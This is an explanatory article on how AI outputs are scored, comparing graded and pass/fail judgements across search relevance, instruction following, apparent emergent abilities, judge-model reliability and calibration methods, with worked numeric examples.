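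where Gᵢ is the grade of the document in position i, from 0 to 3.

For example, a shopper asks about returning a gift without a receipt, and two search engines each return four passages. The first engine's passages have grades 3, 1, 0 and 1, with the complete gift policy first. The second's have grades 1, 1, 0 and 3, with the policy last.

- First engine: 3 + 1/1 + 0 + 1/2 = 4.5
- Second engine: 1 + 1/1 + 0 + 3/2 = 3.5

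With binary labels, both lists become 1, 1, 0, 1 and both score 2.5. The difference that matters most to the shopper is gone.

To make scores comparable across questions, evaluators divide DCG by the score of the best possible ordering, which gives normalised DCG, or nDCG. If no other passages are relevant, the best order here is 3, 1, 1, 0, which scores 4.63. The first engine's nDCG is then 0.97 and the second's is 0.76. (Many later versions of the formula divide by log₂(i + 1), so that the second position is discounted too.)

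Järvelin and Kekäläinen tried nDCG on five systems from TREC, using 20 topics. When every relevant document counted equally, systems D and E were practically tied, at 0.335 and 0.331. When marginal, fairly relevant and highly relevant documents were worth 1, 10 and 100, D led E by 0.279 to 0.247, and system A dropped from fourth place to last. One statistical test showed a significant difference between D and A with the graded weights, but no significant differences with the binary ones. A second kind of test showed none with either. With only 20 topics, this was more a demonstration of the measure than proof that D was better.

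The weights are arbitrary, since nothing about a highly relevant document makes it worth exactly 100 marginal ones. Järvelin and Kekäläinen agree, but they point out that weighting the two equally is also arbitrary and has less support from research on how people judge relevance. They recommend trying several sets of weights to see whether the ranking holds. A binary label rules out that test because it fixes the weights in advance.

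Voorhees (2001), in *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, reached a similar result with web pages. TREC's assessors used three grades and also picked the best page for each topic. Systems ranked differently depending on whether all relevant pages counted or only the highly relevant ones. Rankings based only on highly relevant pages could be unstable because there were so few such pages, and assessors often disagreed about which page was best. Raising the cut-off therefore isn't a good substitute for grades. Voorhees found that DCG gave steadier results, since it uses every relevant page but gives highly relevant ones more weight. According to TREC's *Main Web Relevance Judgments*, the organisers still converted the three grades to yes/no labels for the official scores.

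### Relevance grades from judge models

Judge models now do much of this grading. According to *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), researchers at Microsoft's search engine Bing announced that models had replaced human annotators for some of its production judgements. The paper also notes that with finer grades, assessors disagree more and need more detailed guidelines and training.

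Collecting grades first can improve a judge's final pass/fail flags. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) compares models with human assessors on two TREC test sets and finds that the models overrate relevance whether they give grades or yes/no answers. On the graded scale, they rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade but often called it marginally or moderately relevant. Applying TREC's usual cut-off to these grades produced fewer overrated passages than asking the models for yes/no answers directly. One likely reason is that an uncertain judge can grade a weak passage as marginal, which the cut-off counts as irrelevant, while a yes/no question offers no middle option.

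The judges' chance-corrected agreement with people was consistently lower for exact grades than for yes/no answers, as one would expect when there are more ways to disagree. *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025) reports an extreme case in which Mistral, given prompts written by language models, had an average agreement with people of 0.405 on binary relevance and 0.008 on graded relevance. Because that agreement was so close to chance, the grades would have been nearly useless for any measure built on them.

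The choice of measure also affects how much a judge's errors matter. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of document search in Brazilian Portuguese, finds that judge models were too generous but still ranked search systems reliably under nDCG for the first ten results and under mean reciprocal rank, which depends on how high the first relevant document appears. The judges were inadequate for comparing systems by the share of the first ten results that were relevant, or by the share of all relevant documents found in those ten. Mean reciprocal rank needs only binary labels, so grades can't fully explain the difference. Both reliable measures take a document's position into account, while the other two only count relevant documents.

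### All of the instructions or most of them

Instruction adherence raises a different problem because one output often has to follow many instructions. The store might tell its assistant to keep replies under 100 words, link to the policy page, avoid promising delivery dates and end with an offer of help. An evaluator can calculate the share of instructions a reply follows, or pass the reply only if it follows them all.

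IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, reports both instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy. *LIFT* (2026), a newer benchmark for the same skill, credits it as the first to make instruction following measurable. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword exactly three times. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that the model met, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where it met every instruction. *EIFBENCH* (2025) expresses this all-or-nothing rule as a product. Each requirement scores 1 or 0, and the scores are multiplied, so a single 0 makes the result 0. Averaging the same scores gives the share of requirements met.

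The two figures drift apart as the number of instructions grows. If a model meets each instruction with probability p, and failures are independent, it meets all k of them with probability pᵏ:

| Instructions per output | Each met 95% of the time | Each met 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% pass | 90% pass |
| 3 | 86% pass | 73% pass |
| 10 | 60% pass | 35% pass |
| 12 | 54% pass | 28% pass |
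| 40 | 13% pass | 1.5% pass |

IFEval prompts contain at most three instructions, so the difference is moderate. Real products set more requirements. *SEIF* (2026) describes AgentIF, a benchmark drawn from 50 real applications of AI agents, whose sets of instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements. LIFT's survey of the field lists one benchmark with up to 40 requirements. If each output had to meet ten independent instructions, a model would have to meet each one about 99% of the time for 90% of its outputs to pass.

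Failures usually aren't independent, which makes the pass/fail flag harder to interpret. Suppose a model meets each of ten instructions 95% of the time. If its failures always happen together, 5% of outputs fail every instruction and 95% pass. If they never happen together, half of all outputs fail, each on a single instruction. The share of instructions met is 95% in both cases. In the first case, an engineer might look for one kind of input that makes the model fail, and in the second, might tighten individual instructions. Both the pass rate and the share of instructions met are needed to tell which case is closer.

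Newer benchmarks set harder tasks but still use yes/no checks. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports both kinds of accuracy for IFEval and for IFBench, a successor with 58 types of instruction. *ComplexIF* (2026) spreads many instructions over a multi-turn conversation. A program checks the instructions about format, and a judge model checks those about meaning. After testing 14 models, its developers describe the benchmark as far from solved. A low score on such a benchmark may partly reflect how many instructions an output must satisfy at once, so readers need to know which of the two rates a headline figure reports.

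Degree can disappear within a single instruction as well. If the store asks for a price next to each of five products and the assistant gives four, a yes/no check records the same failure as if it had given none. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judge models, therefore labels each requirement "yes", "partial" or "no". (Dividing a judgement into small checks is also a method of rating, with its own effects on reliability.)

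All-or-nothing scoring is right when one failure ruins the output. A data file with a missing bracket is useless to the program that reads it, even if everything else is perfect, but a reply of 104 words instead of 100 is still useful. Most sets of instructions contain both kinds of requirement. LIFT's survey describes one benchmark, CF-Bench, that deals with this by ranking its requirements by priority.

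### Sudden jumps in ability

The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. If a model's success rate on each of ten instructions rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, its all-or-nothing pass rate rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether some famous jumps in language models' abilities arose this way.

Wei and colleagues (2022) described what they called emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. This worried safety researchers, because a model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

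Their explanation starts from the finding that models predict text steadily better as they grow. In their simplified model, the average error per token (a small piece of text, such as a digit) falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), which also changes smoothly. An exact-match score requires all k tokens to be right, so accuracy is roughly that chance raised to the power of k. If the chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, exact-match accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. This approximation assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers aren't, but the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves.

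"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When answers were scored by exact match, accuracy jumped sharply as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved gradually. The small models had seemed unable to do the sums because the test had too few questions to detect their low accuracy. With more questions, they were right more often than chance.

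They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives 1 if the model ranks the right option first and 0 otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

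In their last experiment, they created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they turned each score into a flag by counting only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the same networks seemed to gain a new "ability" suddenly at a certain size.

Schaeffer and colleagues limited their conclusion to some of the reported abilities and said that language models might still have emergent ones. Later research supports that caution. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four of twelve benchmarks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The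 threshold was the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for two of the four benchmarks with the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. This is good evidence against a pure scoring effect, although the Brier score had already begun to improve before the threshold. They reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is doing better at the task. Their curves also rise gradually after the threshold, so they show a delayed start more than a sudden jump.

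In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, they followed the calculation from the model's raw probabilities to its final score and found that each step weakened the relationship between performance and scale. Accuracy depends on whether the right option has a higher probability than a few specific wrong ones, so a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

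Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a kind of jump that finer scoring doesn't remove. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden leap if the run failed at one size and succeeded at the next.

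The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the error on the worst token in each answer. They found a similar split on multiple-choice exam questions after resetting part of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and retraining it 80 times. One group never relearned the answer format and scored near zero, while the other scored at least as well as guessing. Full training runs of large models are too expensive to repeat this often, so nobody knows how common such splits are at that scale. Where they occur, it is fair to say that a single model has or hasn't learned the task, but the average over many runs is misleading.

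*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps, since some sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and within models during training. It recommends rechecking any reported jump with a continuous measure. It is still unclear which of the jumps that remain after this check reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

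## Whether raters can use finer scales reliably

Extra grades are only useful if raters apply them consistently. FaithBench's annotators agreed less when borderline labels counted as a separate category. If a rater would give the same answer a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow, the difference between those grades is weak evidence of the answer's quality. Some engineers conclude that evaluators should ask for a pass or a fail from the start.

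### The case for pass or fail

Hamel Husain, an engineer who advises companies on evaluating AI products, argued for pass/fail judgements over graded scales in July 2025. He said that raters use neighbouring grades inconsistently and favour the middle of the scale, that graded scales need larger samples, and that a yes/no choice forces a team to make its criteria clear.

The store's refund answer shows why this appeals to people who have to fix a product. One rater might give it a 4 because the passage supports most of it, and another a 3 because the five-day promise could mislead a shopper. Both grades are defensible, but an engineer can't tell what to change from their average of 3.5. If the question is "Does the answer promise anything the documents don't mention?", both raters will probably say yes, and the engineer will know what to look for.

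The improvement in this example comes more from the wording of the question than from the number of possible answers. "Is this a good answer?" is also a yes/no question, and two raters could easily disagree about it. A scale can be worded precisely too. With VeriGray's decision tree, for instance, annotators answer a series of specific questions to reach one of several labels.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *CheckEval* that judge models struggle to apply subjective criteria on a 1-to-5 scale, particularly when the texts are all good, and that the results depend too much on which model does the judging. They contrast a clear question, "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?", with asking how well the sentence follows standard grammar.

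### Whether scales need larger samples

The claim about sample size is wrong if the flag comes from applying a cutoff to a grade the rater has already given. The cutoff only discards information, so detecting the same effect usually takes more outputs, not fewer.

Answers to a separate yes/no question may contain less noise than grades. Suppose that 40% of the variation in raters' impressions on a 1-to-5 scale reflects real differences between outputs and 60% is noise. Five equally common grades keep about 90% of the shared variance, so they retain 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 of the information in perfect scores. A more specific yes/no question might raise the share reflecting real differences to 80%. If half the outputs pass, the answers keep 64% of the shared variance and retain 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.51 of the information, which makes 100 yes/no answers as informative as about 140 grades.

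A better scale reverses the result. With clear definitions for each grade, the real share might be 70%, and the grades would retain 0.63, making 100 grades worth about 125 yes/no answers. The scale also has an advantage when pass rates are high. When 90% of outputs pass, yes/no answers keep only 34% of the shared variance, and the amount they retain falls from 0.51 to 0.27, which is less than even the noisy grades retain.

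These calculations assume that both questions measure the same quality. A very specific question may get consistent answers partly because it covers less. Raters will agree about whether a reply mentions the receipt, but that question leaves out most of what makes the reply good or bad.

Husain's claim does hold for a team that wants to know the share of outputs at each grade. In a test of 200 outputs, a grade that raters give 3% of the time turns up about six times, too few to compare two systems on that grade. Comparing the systems' average grades avoids this problem.

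### How consistently people and models grade

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies tended to find that people rated machine-written language more consistently on continuous or fine-grained scales than on coarse or yes/no ones.

Li and colleagues compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six judge models each scored 150 items on every scale. The items came from six benchmarks covering subjects such as toxic language, moral choices and the quality of summaries. They measured how closely the students' average scores matched the models' using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10.

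The best scale was 0 to 100 for judging how similar two sentences are and 0 to 10 for judging open-ended replies. But the raters could use fractions on every scale, so anyone who would have given a 7 out of 10 could give a 3.5 out of 5. The experiment therefore compares ranges of numbers and can't show whether fewer grades would help. It also didn't include a pass/fail scale.

Li and colleagues also measured the reliability of each panel's average score. For summaries rated on the 0-to-5 scale, it was 0.930 for the twelve students and 0.573 for the six models. The standard formula for the effect of panel size implies about 0.53 for a single student and 0.18 for a single model. Averaging several people's grades for each item can therefore produce reliable scores, but one person's grade is much noisier. Reliability is so low for the models partly because some are harsher than others, which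 matters less when the same model grades everything.

Judge models tend to bunch their grades near the top of a scale, whereas Husain describes raters defaulting to the middle. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models grade a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. Each model graded every answer ten times on a 1-to-5 scale and ten times on a 1-to-10 scale. On the 1-to-10 scale, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even the rejected answers an average grade between 7 and 8.

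The grades also changed from run to run. The most stable judges gave their most common grade only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable 40% to 50%. They varied because each grade was sampled at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the choice is). At a temperature of zero, a judge gives its most likely grade every time, which hides the variation but doesn't make that grade more accurate. A yes/no verdict has the same problem when "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely.

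Adding grades barely helped these judges tell good answers from bad ones. Averaged over the 12 models, the preferred and rejected answers tied in 53% of pairs with five grades and in 36% with ten. If a tie counts as half right, average accuracy, measured against GPT-4's preferences, rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%, so the extra grades broke ties little better than chance. This result supports Husain's doubts about neighbouring grades, at least for these judges. All 12 were open models with about 70 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger judges might make better use of the extra grades.

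### The same judge asked both ways

The most direct test is to ask one judge for both a grade and a yes/no verdict on the same output. Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026), in *RECITE*, did this in a study where language models revised the rules on who may join a clinical trial. GPT-4o compared each revision with the one that the trial's organisers had actually made. It gave a grade from 0 to 4, where 3 meant good correspondence with minor differences and 4 meant essentially identical. It also gave a separate verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The table shows the results for four of the models, each tested on 3,116 cases:

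| Model that wrote the revisions | Verdict "correct" | Grade 3 or 4 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 75.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 66.5% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23% | 77.0% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38% | 61.6% | 37.2% |

The verdicts are close to what a cut-off at 4 would give and far from what a cut-off at 3 would give. The yes/no question therefore applied a strict threshold that the instructions never set. The threshold affects how the models rank, since Llama-3.1-70B is the best of the four by verdict but the worst by the share of revisions graded 3 or higher. A reader who saw only the verdicts would think that GPT-4.1 nearly always failed, although two-thirds of its revisions differed from the real ones in minor ways at most.

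Ten experts also rated 160 of the cases. The judge's agreement with them was 0.69 for grades and 0.29 for verdicts, and the second figure varied about three times as much. Ro and Abbasi-Asl therefore used the grades as their main measure. But the gap overstates the advantage of grades, because the two figures are different statistics. The figure for grades is a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as one-sixteenth as serious as one between 0 and 4, while every disagreement over a yes/no verdict counts in full. A fairer test would cut the grades at 3 or 4 and compare the resulting flags with the experts' verdicts, but the paper doesn't report one. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* compared flags cut from grades with direct yes/no flags for search results, and the comparison favoured the flags cut from grades.

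Asking for a pass or fail doesn't necessarily make a judge stricter either. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), seven judge models and 48 human experts graded university-level mathematical proofs written by language models. They used six grades from 0 to 1, and a proof needed 0.9 to pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Of the proofs the experts failed, Llama passed 74.8% and GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 38.0%.

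The researchers suspected that the six-grade scale might be confusing the judges, so they also tried strict pass/fail prompts. The same pattern of leniency remained, although they give no rates. In other runs they let the judges write a critique, and the judges often identified a serious flaw in a proof and then passed it. The judges already had detailed criteria for each problem, so unclear criteria can't easily explain the errors.

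The evidence favours yes/no questions about something specific, such as whether an answer names a date that the documents don't contain. It counts against asking for an overall pass/fail verdict, because the judge then applies a threshold that the evaluator can't see or change. For overall quality, a scale with a written definition for each grade is better, particularly if several raters grade each output or the pass mark might change later.

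### Averaging a judge's probabilities

A judge model calculates a probability for every possible grade before it returns one. An evaluator with access to those probabilities can average the grades, weighting each by its probability, instead of keeping only the likeliest. Suppose a judge produces these probabilities for three of the store's answers:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest grade | Average |
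|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 | 3.3 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 | 5 | 3.3 |

The average for A is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.3. A and B have the same most likely grade, but their averages are a full grade apart. C's most likely grade is the highest of the three, even though the judge has a 40% chance of giving it a 1.

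The average also loses information. B and C both score 3.3, though B is probably a middling answer and C is either excellent or terrible. A team that wants a person to check the doubtful cases needs to store the probabilities, or at least a measure of their spread, along with the average.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this method on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The average was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges graded each answer separately from 1 to 9, without first writing an explanation, using the average raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

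Much of the gain came from the 17% of pairs in which GPT-4o's most likely grades tied. In those pairs, the averages favoured the better answer 72% of the time. Giving GPT-4o 99 grades instead of 9 didn't reduce the ties, which rose slightly to 20% of pairs. On both scales, the probabilities contained finer distinctions than the grades did.

Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before grading can remove some of this information. Once the judge has written an explanation, most of the probability tends to fall on the grade that fits it. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the probabilities fell from about 10% of the scale's length to 4%. Across the four judges, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when grades were averaged and by 1.4 points when the most likely grade was used. Most of the gain came from the smaller models, as the accuracy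 of GPT-4o's averaged grades rose only from 87.4% to 88.0%. Explanations help people check grades, so a small gain in accuracy may not be worth losing them.

An evaluator can use the probability of a "yes" in a similar way. Girrbach and colleagues compared this with ordinary and averaged grades from the same judges. The first row of results below is the share of pairs in which Llama 3.3 70B scored the better answer higher, and the second is the correlation between its scores and reference ratings from people or GPT-4:

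| Measure | Probability of "yes" | Grade from 1 to 10 | Averaged grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 75% | 76% | 80% |
| Correlation with ratings | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The probability of "yes" was about as good as the grade for choosing between two answers, but worse at showing how good an answer was. Girrbach and colleagues found that these probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to show degrees of quality. Averaging doesn't work for every judge. With Qwen3 14B, it reduced accuracy on pairs from 74% to 64% and the correlation from 0.53 to 0.29, so evaluators should test it on their own judge before relying on it.

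### Adding up yes/no checks

Another way to get a graded score is to ask many specific yes/no questions and count the answers. *Ask, Don't Judge*, by Cho, Chawla and colleagues, presents BinEval, a system in which a language model turns a task's instructions into a list of questions and a judge answers each one independently. The score is the share of questions answered "yes". NotesByLex's blog post on the paper, *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, gives the formula for converting this score to a scale from a to b: score × (b − a) + a.

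Suppose the store checks its answers about returns with four questions. The first answer is the one with the five-day promise. The second tells the shopper she has 60 days, needs the receipt and will get a full refund.

| Check | Five-day promise | 60-day return period |
|---|---|---|
| Does the return period match the policy? | Yes | No |
| Does the receipt rule match the policy? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the policy support everything said about when the money arrives? | No | Yes |
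| Does the policy support everything said about the amount? | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On a 1-to-5 scale, both answers get 0.75 × 4 + 1 = 4. The total doesn't show which check failed. A shopper who believes the first answer may wait longer than expected for her money, while one who believes the second may miss the deadline and get nothing. The store can tell the two answers apart only if it keeps the result of each check. It could also give the return period more weight, but different faults could still produce the same total.

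The wording of the checks also affects the score. The first answer gets a "yes" on the amount because it doesn't mention one, so an answer that says less has fewer ways to fail. Overlapping questions penalise the same mistake twice. Lee and colleagues use a model to remove redundant questions and those where a "yes" wouldn't mean better quality. They have people choose the topics, because models tended to confuse criteria such as coherence and fluency. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, describes a method that also splits broad checks into narrower ones and looks for conflicting checks.

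Checklists can make the choice of judge model matter less. Lee and colleagues compared their checklist with G-Eval, which asks for a single grade, on 1,600 summaries that people had rated. Across 12 judge models, the correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 with G-Eval and from 0.41 to 0.55 with the checklist, and it was higher with the checklist for every model. On a set of conversations, the correlation was higher with the checklist for 10 of the models and lower for two.

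These results support asking yes/no questions, but not storing only a single pass or fail. A checklist of 20 yes/no questions has 21 possible totals, so it is a finer scale than the 1-to-5 grade it replaces. One yes/no question per quality can be too coarse. UniEval, an older system that works this way, had almost no correlation with people's ratings of fluency, according to NotesByLex.

BinEval had the best average correlation with people's ratings of summaries, and it improved most on factual consistency, where each question can address one kind of error. It did worse than G-Eval on relevance, and rewriting the questions to fix past mistakes improved its results on the other three qualities but not on relevance. The blog attributes this to relevance being a broad judgement that doesn't divide neatly into independent checks. A summary can get every fact right and still omit the article's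 main point.

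## Calibration of scores and error rates of flags

The answer that promised a refund within five days scored 0.75 on the store's checklist, and the judge gave it 4 out of 5. A share of checks passed and a grade aren't probabilities, so these scores don't mean that such answers are sound 75% or 80% of the time. To find out how often answers graded 4 have problems, the store has to have people check a sample of them. If 30 out of 200 contain an unsupported claim, the chance that an answer graded 4 contains one is about 15%.

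When a judge answers "0.8" to a request for a probability, that number also needs to be checked against how often the judge is right, because the judge generates it as text and nothing in that process ties it to accuracy. Evaluators can also read the probabilities that a model calculates for the words "yes" and "no", but these measure how likely the model is to write each word, not how likely the answer is to be correct. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, add that calibration depends on the data as well as the judge, so a score of 0.8 that is accurate on one task may be badly wrong on another.

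### Measuring calibration

Suppose the judge gives each of 100 answers a probability of containing an unsupported claim. To keep the arithmetic short, it uses only three values. People then check every answer:

| Judge's probability | Answers | Answers with an unsupported claim | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

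A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the judge's probability. If the judge is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.1 lies above the diagonal, so answers with that score are riskier than it indicates. The points for 0.5 and 0.9 lie below the diagonal, so those answers are less risky than their scores indicate.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

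ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |observed share − average score|

For the table, this is 0.50 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.16, so the judge is off by 16 percentage points on average. Real scores take many values, so evaluators first sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) warns that the result depends on bin size.

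The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer has an unsupported claim and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A score of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the answer is bad and 0.81 if it isn't. The average squared error over the 100 answers is 0.234. A perfect judge would average 0, and one that always gave a score of 0.5 would average 0.25.

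A low ECE doesn't make a judge useful. Because 36 of the 100 answers are bad, a judge that gave every answer 0.36 would have an ECE of zero without telling any two answers apart. Its Brier score would be 0.230, slightly better than the real judge's. The real judge can somewhat tell good answers from bad ones, but its exaggerated scores cancel out the benefit. Replacing its 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with the observed 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 lowers the Brier score to 0.200.

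### How well judges are calibrated

Most studies measure a judge's confidence in its own verdict. If a judge passes an answer with 90% confidence, its implied chance of a problem is 10%. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models for verdicts and confidence on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12 percentage points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o chose correctly about half the time and had an ECE of 39 points.

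These figures depend heavily on the difficulty of the test. Radharapu and colleagues measured J1-Llama-8B, a model trained to act as a judge, and found an ECE of 26 points on JudgeBench but only 0.7 on RewardBench. RewardBench is easier, and a judge that is always confident looks calibrated when it is nearly always right. If the store tests its judge only on simple questions about opening hours, it could also get a misleadingly low ECE.

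Radharapu and colleagues estimated a judge's confidence without asking it, by training a simple statistical model to predict from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict was right. For the same judge, this halved the ECE on JudgeBench to about 14 points, but the predictions were too cautious on RewardBench, where the ECE rose to 19.

In content moderation, too, a relatively well-calibrated model can make many flagging errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) had six general-purpose models decide whether to flag about 1,400 posts, prompts and replies as harmful. The ECE of their word probabilities ranged from 13 to 37 points, and all six were overconfident. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs but missed 54% of the harmful items.

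Some models do better. According to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model trained to check answers against a reference was reasonably calibrated from the start. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that two leading models got better Brier scores than a human tester on multiple-choice questions, although newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. These measurements all assume that each item has one correct label, which is doubtful when raters disagree.

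### Fitting scores to labelled answers

An evaluator can correct a judge's scores by using labelled answers to learn how to convert the scores into probabilities. The three common methods differ in how flexible this conversion can be.

Temperature scaling uses one number, T. (It shares its name with the sampling temperature because both divide the model's raw outputs by a constant.) It works in four steps:

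1. Convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
2. Divide the log-odds by T.
3. Convert the result back to a probability.
4. Choose the T that makes the outcomes in the labelled data most likely.

With T = 2, a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20. Halving the log-odds gives 1.10, or odds of 3 to 1, so the new score is 0.75. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, and 0.5 does not change. For the 100 answers, the best T is about 2.27. The scores become 0.275, 0.5 and 0.725, and the ECE falls from 0.16 to 0.095.

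Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores or moves a score across 0.5, so it can't change a flag with a threshold of 0.5. Hu fitted one temperature to each moderation model, which cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any flags.

In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026), the judge was close to guessing on several benchmarks, but temperature scaling with a temperature of about 20 reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 24–40 points to at most 6. On a hallucination benchmark, the judge gave every item the same verdict, which calibration couldn't change.

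Platt scaling adds a shift:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The evaluator fits a and b to the labelled data by logistic regression. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that if the score in the formula is a log-odds, temperature scaling is the special case where b = 0. For the 100 answers, the best fit is a = 0.41 and b = −0.47, which turns the scores into 0.20, 0.38 and 0.61, all within two points of the observed shares. Unlike temperature scaling, this fit changes some flags at a threshold of 0.5, because answers that scored exactly 0.5 now pass.

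Platt scaling can also take a 1-to-5 grade as its score and turn a 4 into a probability. To avoid extreme results from small samples, Platt suggested fitting to targets slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) gives these targets as (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for the N₊ positive examples and 1 / (N₋ + 2) for the N₋ negative ones. With 36 bad answers as the positives and 64 good ones as the negatives, the targets would be 0.974 and 0.015.

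Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. Suppose people check ten answers at each of four scores:

| Judge's score | Bad answers out of 10 | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 0.70 |

The answers at 0.6 turned out better than those at 0.4, which breaks the assumption. The method therefore merges the two groups and gives both the combined rate of bad answers, which is 6 out of 20, or 0.30. It repeats this until no neighbouring groups are out of order. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that the result has a lower Brier score on the fitting data than any other rule that keeps the order.

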